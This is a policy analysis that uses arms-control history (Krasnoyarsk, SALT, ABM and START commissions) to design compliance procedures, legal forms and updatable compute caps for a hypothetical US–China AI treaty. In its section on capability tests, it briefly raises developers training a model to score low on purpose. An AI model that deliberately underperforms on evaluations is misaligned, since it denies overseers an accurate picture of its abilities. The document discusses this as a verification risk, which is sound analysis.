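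At least some Soviet officials knew that the Americans were right. Katayev (1986), an arms specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote in an internal note that December that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the ABM Treaty, and that the Americans had received numerous explanations about space. Eleven months later, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, by six senior officials (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987), suggested ways to bargain over the radar. Moscow could suspend work on it if the United States did the same at its radar in Fylingdales, England, and agreed to talks about American radars. As a last resort, the Soviets could remove the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

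By 1988 the case had moved well beyond the SCC. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July Viktor Karpov, who had been the first Soviet deputy commissioner, publicly denied any violation but offered to dismantle the radar in return for nine or ten more years of the treaty. The next month Karpov told the American negotiator William Burns over lunch that the Soviets recognised the radar was in the wrong place, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The formal review of the treaty that month still ended without agreement. When the two foreign ministers met in September, their experts disagreed about how much of the radar had to be destroyed. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviets offered to destroy the face of the transmitter and keep the building for a space research centre. The Americans wanted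 both the transmitter and receiver structures eliminated, because either would give the Soviets a head start on a missile defence.

Mikhail Gorbachev promised President Bush in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister and one of the six officials who had signed the 1987 memorandum, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation. He said the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviets began dismantling the radar in May 1990, nearly seven years after its discovery.

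Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence under Reagan, explained such failures in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* by arguing that the SCC was a technical forum for ambiguities, while the real problem was violations. His explanation fits Krasnoyarsk, but not the 41 launchers that the Soviets failed to dismantle on time in early 1976. They admitted that breach in the SCC and corrected it by finishing work they had already begun. At Krasnoyarsk they would have had to admit that their explanation was false and demolish an enormous building. How hard a breach was to admit and repair probably mattered more than whether it was a violation or an ambiguity.

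### A suspicious steel mill in Ohio

This example is hypothetical, and neither government has proposed the rules in it. Suppose the United States and China have capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP and agreed to declare every site with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Chinese analysts notice that a closed steel mill in Ohio, which is not on the American declaration, has new cooling equipment and draws about 56 megawatts. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, that is enough power for 40,000 chips, which could complete 10^26 FLOP in 59 days. The mill could instead house a cryptocurrency mine, which would produce as much heat.

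| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chinese analysts report the site. |
| 1–5 | Chinese agencies look for a second kind of evidence and choose questions that protect their sources. |
| 6 | Beijing decides to ask. |
| 7 | The Chinese commissioner sends a written notice. Washington orders the operator to keep all its records. |
| 10 | Washington sends its first answer. |
| 12 | The commissioners hold an urgent session. |
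| 14 | If the question is still open, temporary limits on the site begin. |
| 21 | Inspectors visit under managed access. |
| 28 | The inspectors and their hosts sign a factual report. |
| 35 | China closes the case or refers it to ministers. |
| 49 | The ministers' time runs out. |

The notice should include four questions and, as the Americans did with the silo doors, what it would take to close the case.

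| Question | An acceptable answer | An unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the building for, and who runs it? | It is a cryptocurrency mine. Washington names the operator and offers to show inspectors the machines. | It is "a commercial facility". |
| How many AI chips does it hold, and when did they start work? | Washington gives serial numbers and dates that fit the power use. | The number is too small to explain the power use. |
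| Why did nobody declare it? | The operator missed the deadline. A full declaration comes with the answer. | The operator considers the site confidential. |
| What is the largest computation it has run? | The chips have worked only in small groups, and inspectors can check the job records and cables. | A letter from the operator says there was no large training run. |

A late declaration would break the reporting rule even if the site had never trained a model. The commission could record the breach, make sure the operator had corrected it and close the case.

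The process could stall before China raised its question. The Soviets first tested the SS-19 missile in April 1973, but the Americans did not question its size in the SCC until early 1975. Analysts needed time to estimate the missile's volume, and officials disagreed about how to approach the problem. The leaders in Beijing and Washington could save time by approving a standard first notice in advance, so that a commissioner could send it without waiting for a new decision from them.

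Washington might then miss the deadline on day 10 if it had no legal power to make the operator answer. The visit on day 21 could be delayed if the mill had a military tenant and Washington argued that the agreement did not apply, as the Soviets did about their test ranges. The agreement should keep the deadlines in force during such a dispute. Even if both governments accepted that a breach had occurred, they might disagree about the remedy, such as whether the operator had to remove all its chips or only disconnect some of them.

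An honest explanation would also be less reassuring than it was for the silos. Converting a silo would have taken months, and the Americans might have seen it, but chips can change tasks overnight. Closing the case might therefore require both a satisfactory answer and a lasting change, such as slower connections between groups of chips.

### Urgent sessions and interim measures

If a commission met every six months, a question would wait about three months on average for the next session. In 91 days, 40,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well over the cap. The same chips could have completed more than twenty runs of 10^26 FLOP, one after another, in the time the United States took to close its case on the III-X silos.

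Even the Ohio timetable would barely be fast enough. If the run began on the day the analysts reported the site, it would be 24 per cent of the way to the cap by day 14 and 60 per cent by day 35. If it began 30 days before the report, it would be 75 per cent of the way by day 14 and would reach the cap on day 29, before China had to decide whether to close the case. With newer chips that did twice as much work for the same power, the run would reach the cap in half the time, so one that began 30 days before the report would have passed the cap before the analysts reported the site.

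The commission therefore needs urgent sessions. The SCC's founding memorandum let either commissioner call one "as soon as possible, following reasonable notice". That wording is too vague for AI. An AI agreement could require a session within five days of written notice, by secure video link if the delegations cannot travel in time.

It also needs interim measures, temporary limits that apply while the facts are in dispute. Ellis had to ask for one at Krasnoyarsk, and Starodubov was free to refuse. By Karpov's account, the Soviets did not stop building until October 1987, and the Los Angeles Times dated the halt a year later. An AI agreement should set the limits in advance and specify that accepting them is not an admission of guilt.

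The limits could come in two stages. As soon as the notice arrived, the operator would have to keep its job records, network logs and saved checkpoints. This would be a small burden, so it could apply to every case. From day 14, the operator would also have to stop any computation that used more than 1,000 chips together, and could not move chips or model weights out of the building. It could still run existing models on smaller groups of chips. The limits would end as soon as inspectors had confirmed the American answer, or on day 35 if Washington had answered the questions and allowed the visit. Otherwise they would last until day 49, which would give Washington a reason to cooperate.

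A paused training run is easier to restart than a paused building project, because the developer can save a checkpoint and resume from it. The pause would still be expensive. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, leaving 40,000 of them idle for 21 days would cost about $40 million, and the developer might lose its lead over a competitor. Each government could therefore be allowed to demand only two such pauses a year, but to make any number of simple requests for information.

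A pause in training would come too late if the run had finished, and the developer might already have copied the weights to another site. A ban on using or releasing the model while the case was open would help if the developer obeyed it, but it would be much harder to check than a pause. Saving a few days at the start of the process would therefore help more than any remedy the ministers could agree on at the end.

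### Fishing, delay and linkage

A government could use compliance questions to fish for secrets. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a question had to be connected in some way to the terms of an agreement, because just asking what the other side was doing somewhere "would lead to madness". The Americans also tried to avoid trivial questions and ones that would use more intelligence resources than the answer was worth. An AI notice should name the rule, the place and what the government sending it has observed. In the Ohio case, China would need to know how many chips had worked together, but not which customer had used them or what data the model had been trained on.

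Governments raise some questions mainly to match the number raised against them. Buchheim said the Soviets insisted on making roughly as many complaints about the United States as the Americans made about them. Graybeal thought this was one reason the Soviets had asked about 177 disused American launchers for Atlas and Titan missiles. Washington had to gather details on every launcher, including who had bought the old sites. Such questions were a nuisance in 1975, but an AI question that led to a pause could delay a competitor's new model, which is another reason to ration pauses.

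Fixed deadlines, like those for disputes under the Iran deal, would make it harder to delay a case by saying nothing. If Washington had not answered by day 10, China could go directly to ministers. China should have a deadline too, so that it could not keep a weak accusation open for use in other arguments. The case might close unless China specified what was still missing within seven days of each answer. But an answer given on time can still be false, as Starodubov's explanation to Ellis was. The timetable therefore includes a visit by inspectors, and it would be much less useful without one.

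Linkage, or making the settlement of one case depend on another, is harder to prevent because both sides may see it as ordinary bargaining. Graybeal called it a mistake and thought the commission should consider each question on its merits. Yet the United States had done it in 1975, when it offered to change its Minuteman shelters as part of a wider settlement. The Soviets tied the Krasnoyarsk radar first to American radars abroad and then to the future of the ABM Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that in 1988 the Americans similarly declared new arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone. This pressure may have helped bring the radar down, but it also meant one unresolved case could block agreements on other weapons.

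The shelter case suggests a better kind of compromise. In 1977 the two governments confirmed a rule that applied to both of them, so neither had to concede something else to get the other to comply. An AI agreement could allow such compromises but forbid a government from withholding an answer in one case until it received something in another. The ban would be particularly important for the United States and China while trade negotiators coordinate their AI talks, because a question about a steel mill in Ohio could easily become part of a bargain over chip exports.

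## Recording what is agreed: the legal force of agreed statements and common understandings

A compromise like the one on missile shelters lasts only if both governments record it in a form they regard as binding. Arms control has at least six such forms, and a document's title does not reliably show how much a government has promised.

### Six ways to write something down

| Form | Example | Usual force |
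|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | the ABM Treaty's ban on space-based missile defences | binding |
| Protocol | START I's inspection rules | binding, usually as part of the treaty |
| Agreed statement | START I's limit of four model silos at a Utah repair base | binding if the parties make it part of the treaty; otherwise a guide to meaning |
| Common understanding | the 1972 exchange on mobile missile defences | evidence of a shared reading; binding only if the parties intend it |
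| Joint statement | the START I statement that a "ton" is a metric ton | usually a guide to meaning |
| Unilateral statement | the American definition of a "heavy" missile | no obligation for the other side |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* explains that START I's 38 agreed statements were an integral part of the treaty. The Senate therefore voted on them, and the parties could change them only by amendment. The 12 joint statements were authoritative interpretations outside the treaty, and the Senate received them for information only, according to the Federation's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*.

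Even so, a Soviet letter promising to eliminate at least 22 launchers for heavy missiles each year did not make clear whether the promise was legally binding. The Soviet foreign minister had to send a separate letter confirming that it was, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

START I's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission then gave the term "joint statement" more legal force. Its series began with the *Joint Statement on Designations for Parking Sites* (1991). Under a rule of November 1992, a government that initialled a joint statement recording an agreement consented to be bound by it. One of these texts described the holes, at least 25 millimetres wide, that distinguished training models of the Trident missile from real ones. Under another, time limits began to run at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, counting from the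 day after the event. An AI commission would need a similar rule for incident reports, because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington.

The common understandings of 1972 were looser. On 29 January, the American delegation asked whether the Soviets shared its reading of the ban on mobile missile defences. On 13 April, the Soviets replied that there was a "general common understanding", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty*. When the Americans named each side's test ranges, the Soviets agreed on what a test range was but did not name theirs, saying that national means were enough to identify it.

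A government can reject another government's unilateral statement, or acknowledge it without agreeing. In 1972 the Soviets claimed a right to more missile submarines if America's NATO allies built more, and the United States declared that it did not accept this (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). When Russia stated in a 1997 letter that it expected a START III treaty well before a certain deadline, the United States only took note of the statement in its own letter (Acronym Institute).

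### When a text binds, interprets or amends

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, whatever its title. The main test is whether the governments meant to be legally bound. China is a party to the convention, and the United States is not but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

A commission's text can therefore bind in its own right if the main agreement empowers the commission to issue binding texts or if both governments consent to the text.

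Other texts only help to interpret a treaty. Article 31(3) of the convention requires interpreters to take into account later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and later practice that shows they agree on it. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) contains conclusions explaining this rule by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The parties must knowingly accept the same understanding, which need not be legally binding. A clear, specific text has more weight than a vague one. Silence can also count as accepting the other side's practice when the circumstances call for a reaction, so a commissioner should object promptly to a practice that looks wrong.

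A text that changes the parties' obligations to each other is an amendment. Article 39 lets parties amend a treaty by agreement without prescribing a form, though many treaties add their own procedure. Interpretation and amendment are often hard to tell apart. The conclusions presume that parties who agree on how to apply a treaty mean to interpret it rather than amend it. They add that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty through practice alone.

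Some joint texts have little legal force. The International Law Commission (2018) cites a case about river navigation in which the International Court of Justice gave little weight to joint ministerial communiqués, which set out forms of cooperation that the two states were likely to revise. In a case about whaling, the court found that resolutions adopted by consensus asked governments to consider non-lethal research but did not require it. The lists that the United States and China published in September 2026 look more like the ministerial communiqués than like a treaty.

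Negotiators still worry about how others will use a joint text. For the 1988 review of the ABM Treaty, the U.S. government told its delegation not to accept joint language implying that the remaining compliance issues were unimportant, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*.

Under the 2018 conclusions, parties do not take a position on a treaty's meaning merely by making a temporary practical arrangement. A government could therefore pause a suspicious training run without conceding that the cap covered it. A company's conduct does not count as state practice. But if both governments for years accepted declarations that left out failed training runs, a lawyer could argue that they had agreed not to count such runs.

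Articles 40 and 41 would also apply to a small-club agreement with several parties, unless it set different rules of its own. Every member may take part in negotiating an amendment, and a member that does not accept it stays under the old text. Two members can change the rules between themselves if the treaty permits it. If the treaty neither permits nor prohibits such a change, they can make it only if it leaves the other members' rights and the treaty's purpose intact. A private American–Chinese deal to raise a cap on training would probably fail that test, because the cap protects the other members too.

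### The "heavy" missile that nobody had defined

SALT I prohibited each side from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, but the delegations could not agree on what "heavy" meant. They did agree not to increase the size of silos significantly, and recorded in a common understanding that this meant no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

For the missiles themselves, the Americans had only a unilateral statement, because the Soviets had refused to agree to a definition of a heavy missile. The United States would treat as heavy any missile with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11.

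The SS-19 was about 50 percent larger than the SS-11, and the Soviets fitted it into rebuilt silos. The Americans objected, but Article 31(3) would not have helped them because the two sides had never shared an understanding. SALT II then defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the SS-19 or able to carry more, so the missile Washington had wanted to exclude set the limit for what was permitted.

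If the United States and China could not agree on a definition of "SI incident" and the United States published its own, that definition would not bind China.

A unilateral statement can still be a useful first draft of an agreed one. In April 1972 the United States listed the activities it would regard as testing equipment "in an ABM mode". The SCC took up the subject, and in 1978 the two governments adopted an agreed statement on it.

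### The 1985 dispute over Agreed Statement D

Article V of the ABM Treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based in space. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that was to include lasers and other new technologies, some of them in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced that the treaty allowed such systems to be developed and tested. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the legal argument.

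The argument turned on a short text that the heads of the two delegations had initialled in 1972. Under Agreed Statement D, if either side created defences "based on other physical principles", limits on them would be subject to discussion in the SCC and then to agreement as amendments. Supporters of the new reading argued in three steps:

1. The treaty defined a missile defence system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which was 1972 technology.
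2. Agreed Statement D dealt with other technologies separately, and would have been unnecessary if Article V already covered them.
3. The statement restricted only the deployment of new systems, so a country could develop and test them, even in space.

The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which defends this reading, adds that American officials' statements in 1972 were "imprecise at best".

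Defenders of the traditional reading replied that the word "currently" made the list a set of examples. On that reading, Agreed Statement D still had a purpose. Article III let each side build fixed, land-based defences in two places, and the statement kept new technologies out of them until the parties had agreed on limits. The statement's opening words refer to the duty not to deploy defences except as Article III allowed.

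The traditional reading was stronger because it gave every provision an effect and the US government had followed it until 1985. One government's new reading also cannot be a subsequent agreement, which needs both parties.

The administration said it would keep the programme within the traditional limits for the time being, but the dispute lasted years. Sofaer had relied partly on secret negotiating records that the Senate had not seen when it approved the ABM Treaty, and senators objected that they could not consent to a meaning nobody had shown them. In 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on the condition that the United States would interpret it according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time. The Clinton administration returned to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

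START I had a different rule for new weapons. The Federation of American Scientists notes that if one side deployed a new kind of arm and the other thought the treaty covered it, the two had to discuss it in the commission, but the first side did not have to wait for the outcome. An AI agreement would need to choose between these approaches. Suppose it capped training runs, and a developer found a way to build a more capable model by merging existing ones, with little new training. Under START I's rule, the developer could go ahead during the commission's discussions and would probably finish the model before they ended.

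### The agreed statements of 1997

In the 1990s the United States wanted to build defences against shorter-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not limit. But the treaty prohibited giving such defences the ability to stop long-range missiles, and it drew no precise line between the two kinds of defence. The SCC spent several years negotiating one.

On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreed statements on which missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*. Defences with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second were legal if they were not tested against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or further than 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors were subject to the same test limits and could not be based in space. Each country would decide for itself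 whether a faster system complied. A separate memorandum named the four former Soviet republics as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty.

The Clinton administration argued that the memorandum was not an amendment and did not need the Senate's approval. Many in Congress disagreed, some of them because they would have been glad to see the treaty lapse with the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the Senate required Clinton to submit the memorandum as a condition of its approval of another treaty. Clinton said he would submit the agreed statements as amendments too, once Russia's parliament had approved the START II treaty, which it did in April 2000. He never submitted the 1997 texts, and they had not entered into force when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

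The Senate was not consistent about this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate neither asked for nor received a chance to review the INF Treaty commission's arrangements for Ukraine and Belarus to take part in that treaty. The legal question was similar, but few senators wanted to end the INF Treaty. An AI commission should expect Congress to regard more of its texts as amendments when the main agreement is more controversial.

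### Approval in Washington and Beijing

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but presidents make most international agreements without that vote. Between 1939 and 1989 the United States concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to figures quoted in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley, 2024). An executive agreement can rest on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers (Congressional Research Service, *Treaties and Other International Agreements*, 2001). A commission's working procedures would normally rest on the treaty that created the commission. The SCC's dismantling procedures, for example, entered into force on signature.

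The president has less freedom to make agreements about weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act bars the government from obligating the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments except by treaty or legislation. That rule probably wouldn't cover a cap on commercial training runs, but it might cover a binding limit on military AI.

Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to report other agreements to Congress, originally within 60 days. Bradley and two colleagues examined almost thirty years of reports and found many of them late or missing. Congress tightened the law in 2022. The State Department must now report agreements every month and publish most within 120 days of their entry into force. The same duties cover non-binding texts that could significantly affect foreign policy, except those that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency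 concludes under its own authority. Congress might therefore receive a non-binding AI understanding negotiated by the Treasury but not one negotiated by the National Security Agency. Failure to report an agreement does not invalidate it.

China's Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, as adopted in 1990, also sorts agreements by importance. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties of a political nature, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and those the parties have agreed to ratify. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves or records many others, and ministries can conclude agreements in their own names on matters within their powers. Amendments go through the same procedure as the original agreement. The law covers only instruments that have the nature of a treaty, so a purely political statement falls outside it.

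Under their formal rules, both countries would send a major change back to a legislature. But the Standing Committee is very unlikely to reject an agreement that China's leaders support, so the serious risk of delay is in Washington.

### Choosing a form for AI texts

The table below applies these rules to an imaginary treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. The classification is an inference from arms control practice.

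| Text | Form | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "training run" in the original agreement | treaty text or annexed agreed statement | Senate; Standing Committee |
| Later ruling that a restarted run counts as one run | agreed statement | both commissioners, on instructions |
| Later ruling that runs at military laboratories do not count | amendment | as for the original |
| Cut in the cap to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | amendment | as for the original |
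| Inspection checklist | binding joint statement of the commission | both commissioners |
| Examples of incidents worth reporting | common understanding | both commissioners |
| One government's view of what "superintelligence" means | unilateral statement | that government alone |

A good way to tell an interpretation from an amendment is to ask whether someone reading the treaty in good faith could have found the answer in its words. A developer that restarts a training run after a power failure is plausibly continuing the same run, so the commission can settle that point by interpretation. Exempting military runs would be an amendment, because nothing in the words "training run" excludes them. Changing the cap is also an amendment, whatever the commission calls it, unless the treaty already authorises the commission to adjust the cap.

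An inspection checklist is easier, since it only fills in the details of a right the treaty has already granted. It could specify how many serial numbers inspectors may read and who holds the camera, but it could not let them into a category of building that the treaty leaves out. If American law gave the government no power to admit inspectors to a private data centre, Congress would have to pass a statute first.

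Each text should also state its status, for example, "This agreed statement interprets Article 2 and does not amend it. It binds both parties once both commissioners have signed it." Such wording would have made the second Soviet letter on heavy missiles unnecessary.

### Secret texts and political promises

A confidential text can bind the governments that accept it. One of START I's associated agreements contained the coordinates and site diagrams of missile bases, and the two governments kept it classified. However, the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, and a party cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice or any other UN body. This restriction would matter little to the United States and China, which are unlikely to take each other to court over AI.

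Secrecy is a greater problem under domestic law. The US Case-Zablocki Act lets the State Department withhold classified agreements from the public but not from Congress. A secret text could also regulate only the conduct of inspectors or delegates, not how developers count FLOP.

The main AI agreement might be only a political commitment, like most of what the two governments have announced so far. Article 31(3) applies only to treaties, so the commission's agreed statements would then clarify that commitment without making it legally binding. The United States likewise regarded the Iran deal as a set of political commitments, although a Security Council resolution gave some related measures legal force. The Joint Commission's interpretations could not stop President Trump from leaving the deal.

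A state that breaks a political commitment faces no legal claim, but the other side can still respond with any lawful measure, including many kinds of economic sanctions. Harrington (2016), in *A Remedy for Congressional Exclusion from Contemporary International Agreement Making*, writes that states keep political commitments about as often as treaties. Harrington's only evidence is an article on space law, so the comparison may not hold for a contest over AI.

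Political commitments have been useful where governments could not verify a legal limit. The United States refused to let START I restrict nuclear cruise missiles at sea, partly because it considered such limits impossible to verify. Instead, each side made a political commitment to declare its planned deployments every year and never to exceed 880 missiles. The United States and China could exchange similar forecasts of their developers' largest training runs before either was ready to accept a cap.

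Even a political agreement would need some parts to have legal force. Foreign inspectors need legal protection while they work, and a promise to compensate a developer for leaked secrets is worth little if nobody can enforce it. The governments could put these matters in a separate executive agreement, as START I's negotiators used seven binding letters for points outside the treaty. They would need to label each document clearly as binding or non-binding, because the rules for distinguishing the two are still unsettled. By June 2026, the International Law Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted only five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements, according to its chair in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026).

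## Changing the rules as AI changes

A treaty amendment can take years to get through the Senate, and an AI agreement would often need changes sooner. Arms control treaties let their commissions change working details while the main limits stayed fixed. An AI agreement would need to change its main limits too, because a fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models every year.

### What the arms control commissions could change

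The SCC could discuss changes in the strategic situation and propose amendments to the ABM Treaty, but the two governments had to approve them. It had more freedom with procedures. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration had not asked the Senate to approve the 1974 dismantling procedures because they added no new limits. The commission also negotiated a protocol to speed up the urgent messages the two sides had promised each other under a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. Changes were rare, though. By September 1979 the two sides had amended neither the 1973 regulations nor the 1974 procedures for ABM systems.

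SALT II would have given the SCC the harder job of agreeing on criteria for which future aircraft counted as "heavy bombers". Graybeal said American officials were already having difficulty with the criteria among themselves, before any talks with the Soviets. He warned against letting negotiators "solve" a problem by leaving it to the SCC. The drafters of an AI agreement might be tempted to leave the definition of a dangerous model to their commission in the same way.

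Article XV of START I let the treaty's commission agree on additional measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The commission could also change the treaty's detailed protocols without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. New START gave the BCC the same power over its Protocol. The BCC could therefore revise an inspection procedure but could not raise the limit of 1,550 warheads.

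A cap on training runs is also a substantive obligation, so an AI treaty would have to authorise its commission in advance to change the cap. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent. Its members can tighten the schedules for chemicals it already covers without a new ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, they can do this by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds all of them. The United States and China would be very unlikely to accept being outvoted, but they could let the commission set the cap by consensus anywhere between, say, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, so that the Senate would know the loosest limit it was approving.

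### How quickly a compute cap weakens

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Between two sessions six months apart, it would grow by a factor of

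2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2.

If models could manage eight-hour tasks at one session, they could manage tasks of about 25 hours at the next. The length of the tasks they can manage grows about tenfold over a year.

Some of this progress comes from better algorithms and data, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. The threefold annual fall that Scher and colleagues cite is a fairly low estimate. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows a model as capable as one that would take

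10^24 × r^t FLOP

to train today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the cap allows after one year, in today's FLOP | After two years | Cap needed to hold ability steady for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3× | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^22 |
| 50× | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^20 |

At the tenfold rate, a developer two years from now could use 10^22 FLOP to match what takes 10^24 today. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires no approval or monitoring for runs below 10^22 FLOP. It also lets groups of up to 16 H100s stay outside monitored data centres, and 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days. The thresholds for monitoring and for cluster size would therefore have to fall along with the cap. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that they cannot keep falling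 forever. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably be unworkable.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much faster rate, with the compute requirement halving every two months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found a median of about tenfold, but the results ranged from 2 to 400 and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. The rate is hard to estimate partly because developers often do not publish how much compute they used.

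A cap on training compute might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from a few methods that save more compute in larger training runs. For example, replacing an older type of model with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If a cap stopped developers from scaling up, they would miss the larger savings. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the cap in the draft. Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better training data, which would still help developers under a cap.

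Even a fixed cap would slow AI development considerably. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With efficiency also improving tenfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to using fifty times as much compute each year. A cap would leave only the tenfold gain. Barnett thinks the governments would probably also need to restrict some research if they wanted to hold AI at roughly its present level for more than a few months.

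### Exact limits and general ones

Graybeal thought a treaty should clearly define what it limited, but he also thought too much detail could be a mistake. SALT I prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" without giving figures for speed or altitude. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that with such figures, the other side could have designed a system that stayed just outside them. General wording, like that of the concealment ban, made it easier to raise challenges but left more to argue about.

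A FLOP cap would encourage the same kind of design work. A developer could train a model just under the cap and then let it run much longer on each problem, which Barnett describes as another way to increase ability. It could also train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with 3 per cent of that model's training compute.

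A general rule against "dangerous" models would be harder to evade than an exact cap, but each government would probably judge its own developers' models to be safe. The agreement could use both kinds of rule. Developers would follow the exact cap, and a general clause would let either government question a method that seemed designed to get around it. The developer would not be in breach until the commission had ruled against the method. Companies would therefore not have to guess what was legal, although a clever evasion would work at least once.

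### Ways to keep a limit up to date

**Capability tests** measure what governments are worried about, so in principle they would stay meaningful as algorithms improved. The main drawback is that a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it fully, and it is hard to prove afterwards that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Any given set of tests also becomes too easy as models improve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the organisation's set of tasks, but even the new set contained relatively few that the latest models could not do. Companies now have a reason to score well, but under a treaty they would want low scores and could train a model to do badly. Tests would be safer as a trigger for reviewing the cap than as a replacement for it.

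**An automatic formula** would lower the cap on schedule without further negotiation. For example, if the agreement divided the cap by ten every year, it would be 10^22 FLOP after two years. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability had fallen only threefold a year, that cap would be about 11 times stricter than necessary to hold ability steady. If it had fallen fiftyfold a year, the cap would be 25 times too loose. The formula would also need a lower limit, because after four years the cap would reach 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a little over two days, and no government could police that.

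The parties could tie the formula to a measurement instead, but they would argue about the measurement. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A formula based on that estimate would have raised its assumed growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported and 41 times Google's. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress.

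A formula based on past trends would also be wrong if progress sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, two years of progress would fit into one, and a tenfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability would become a hundredfold fall.

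**Scheduled reviews** let people correct such mistakes, provided they happen often enough. The governments could first decide how far they would let the cap drift before looking at it again. Then

months between reviews = 12 × log(acceptable drift) ÷ log(yearly fall).

If the parties could accept a doubling in what the cap allowed, they would need a review every 3.6 months with a tenfold yearly fall, or every 7.6 months with a threefold yearly fall. Reviews this frequent would be practical only if a technical group prepared the figures beforehand.

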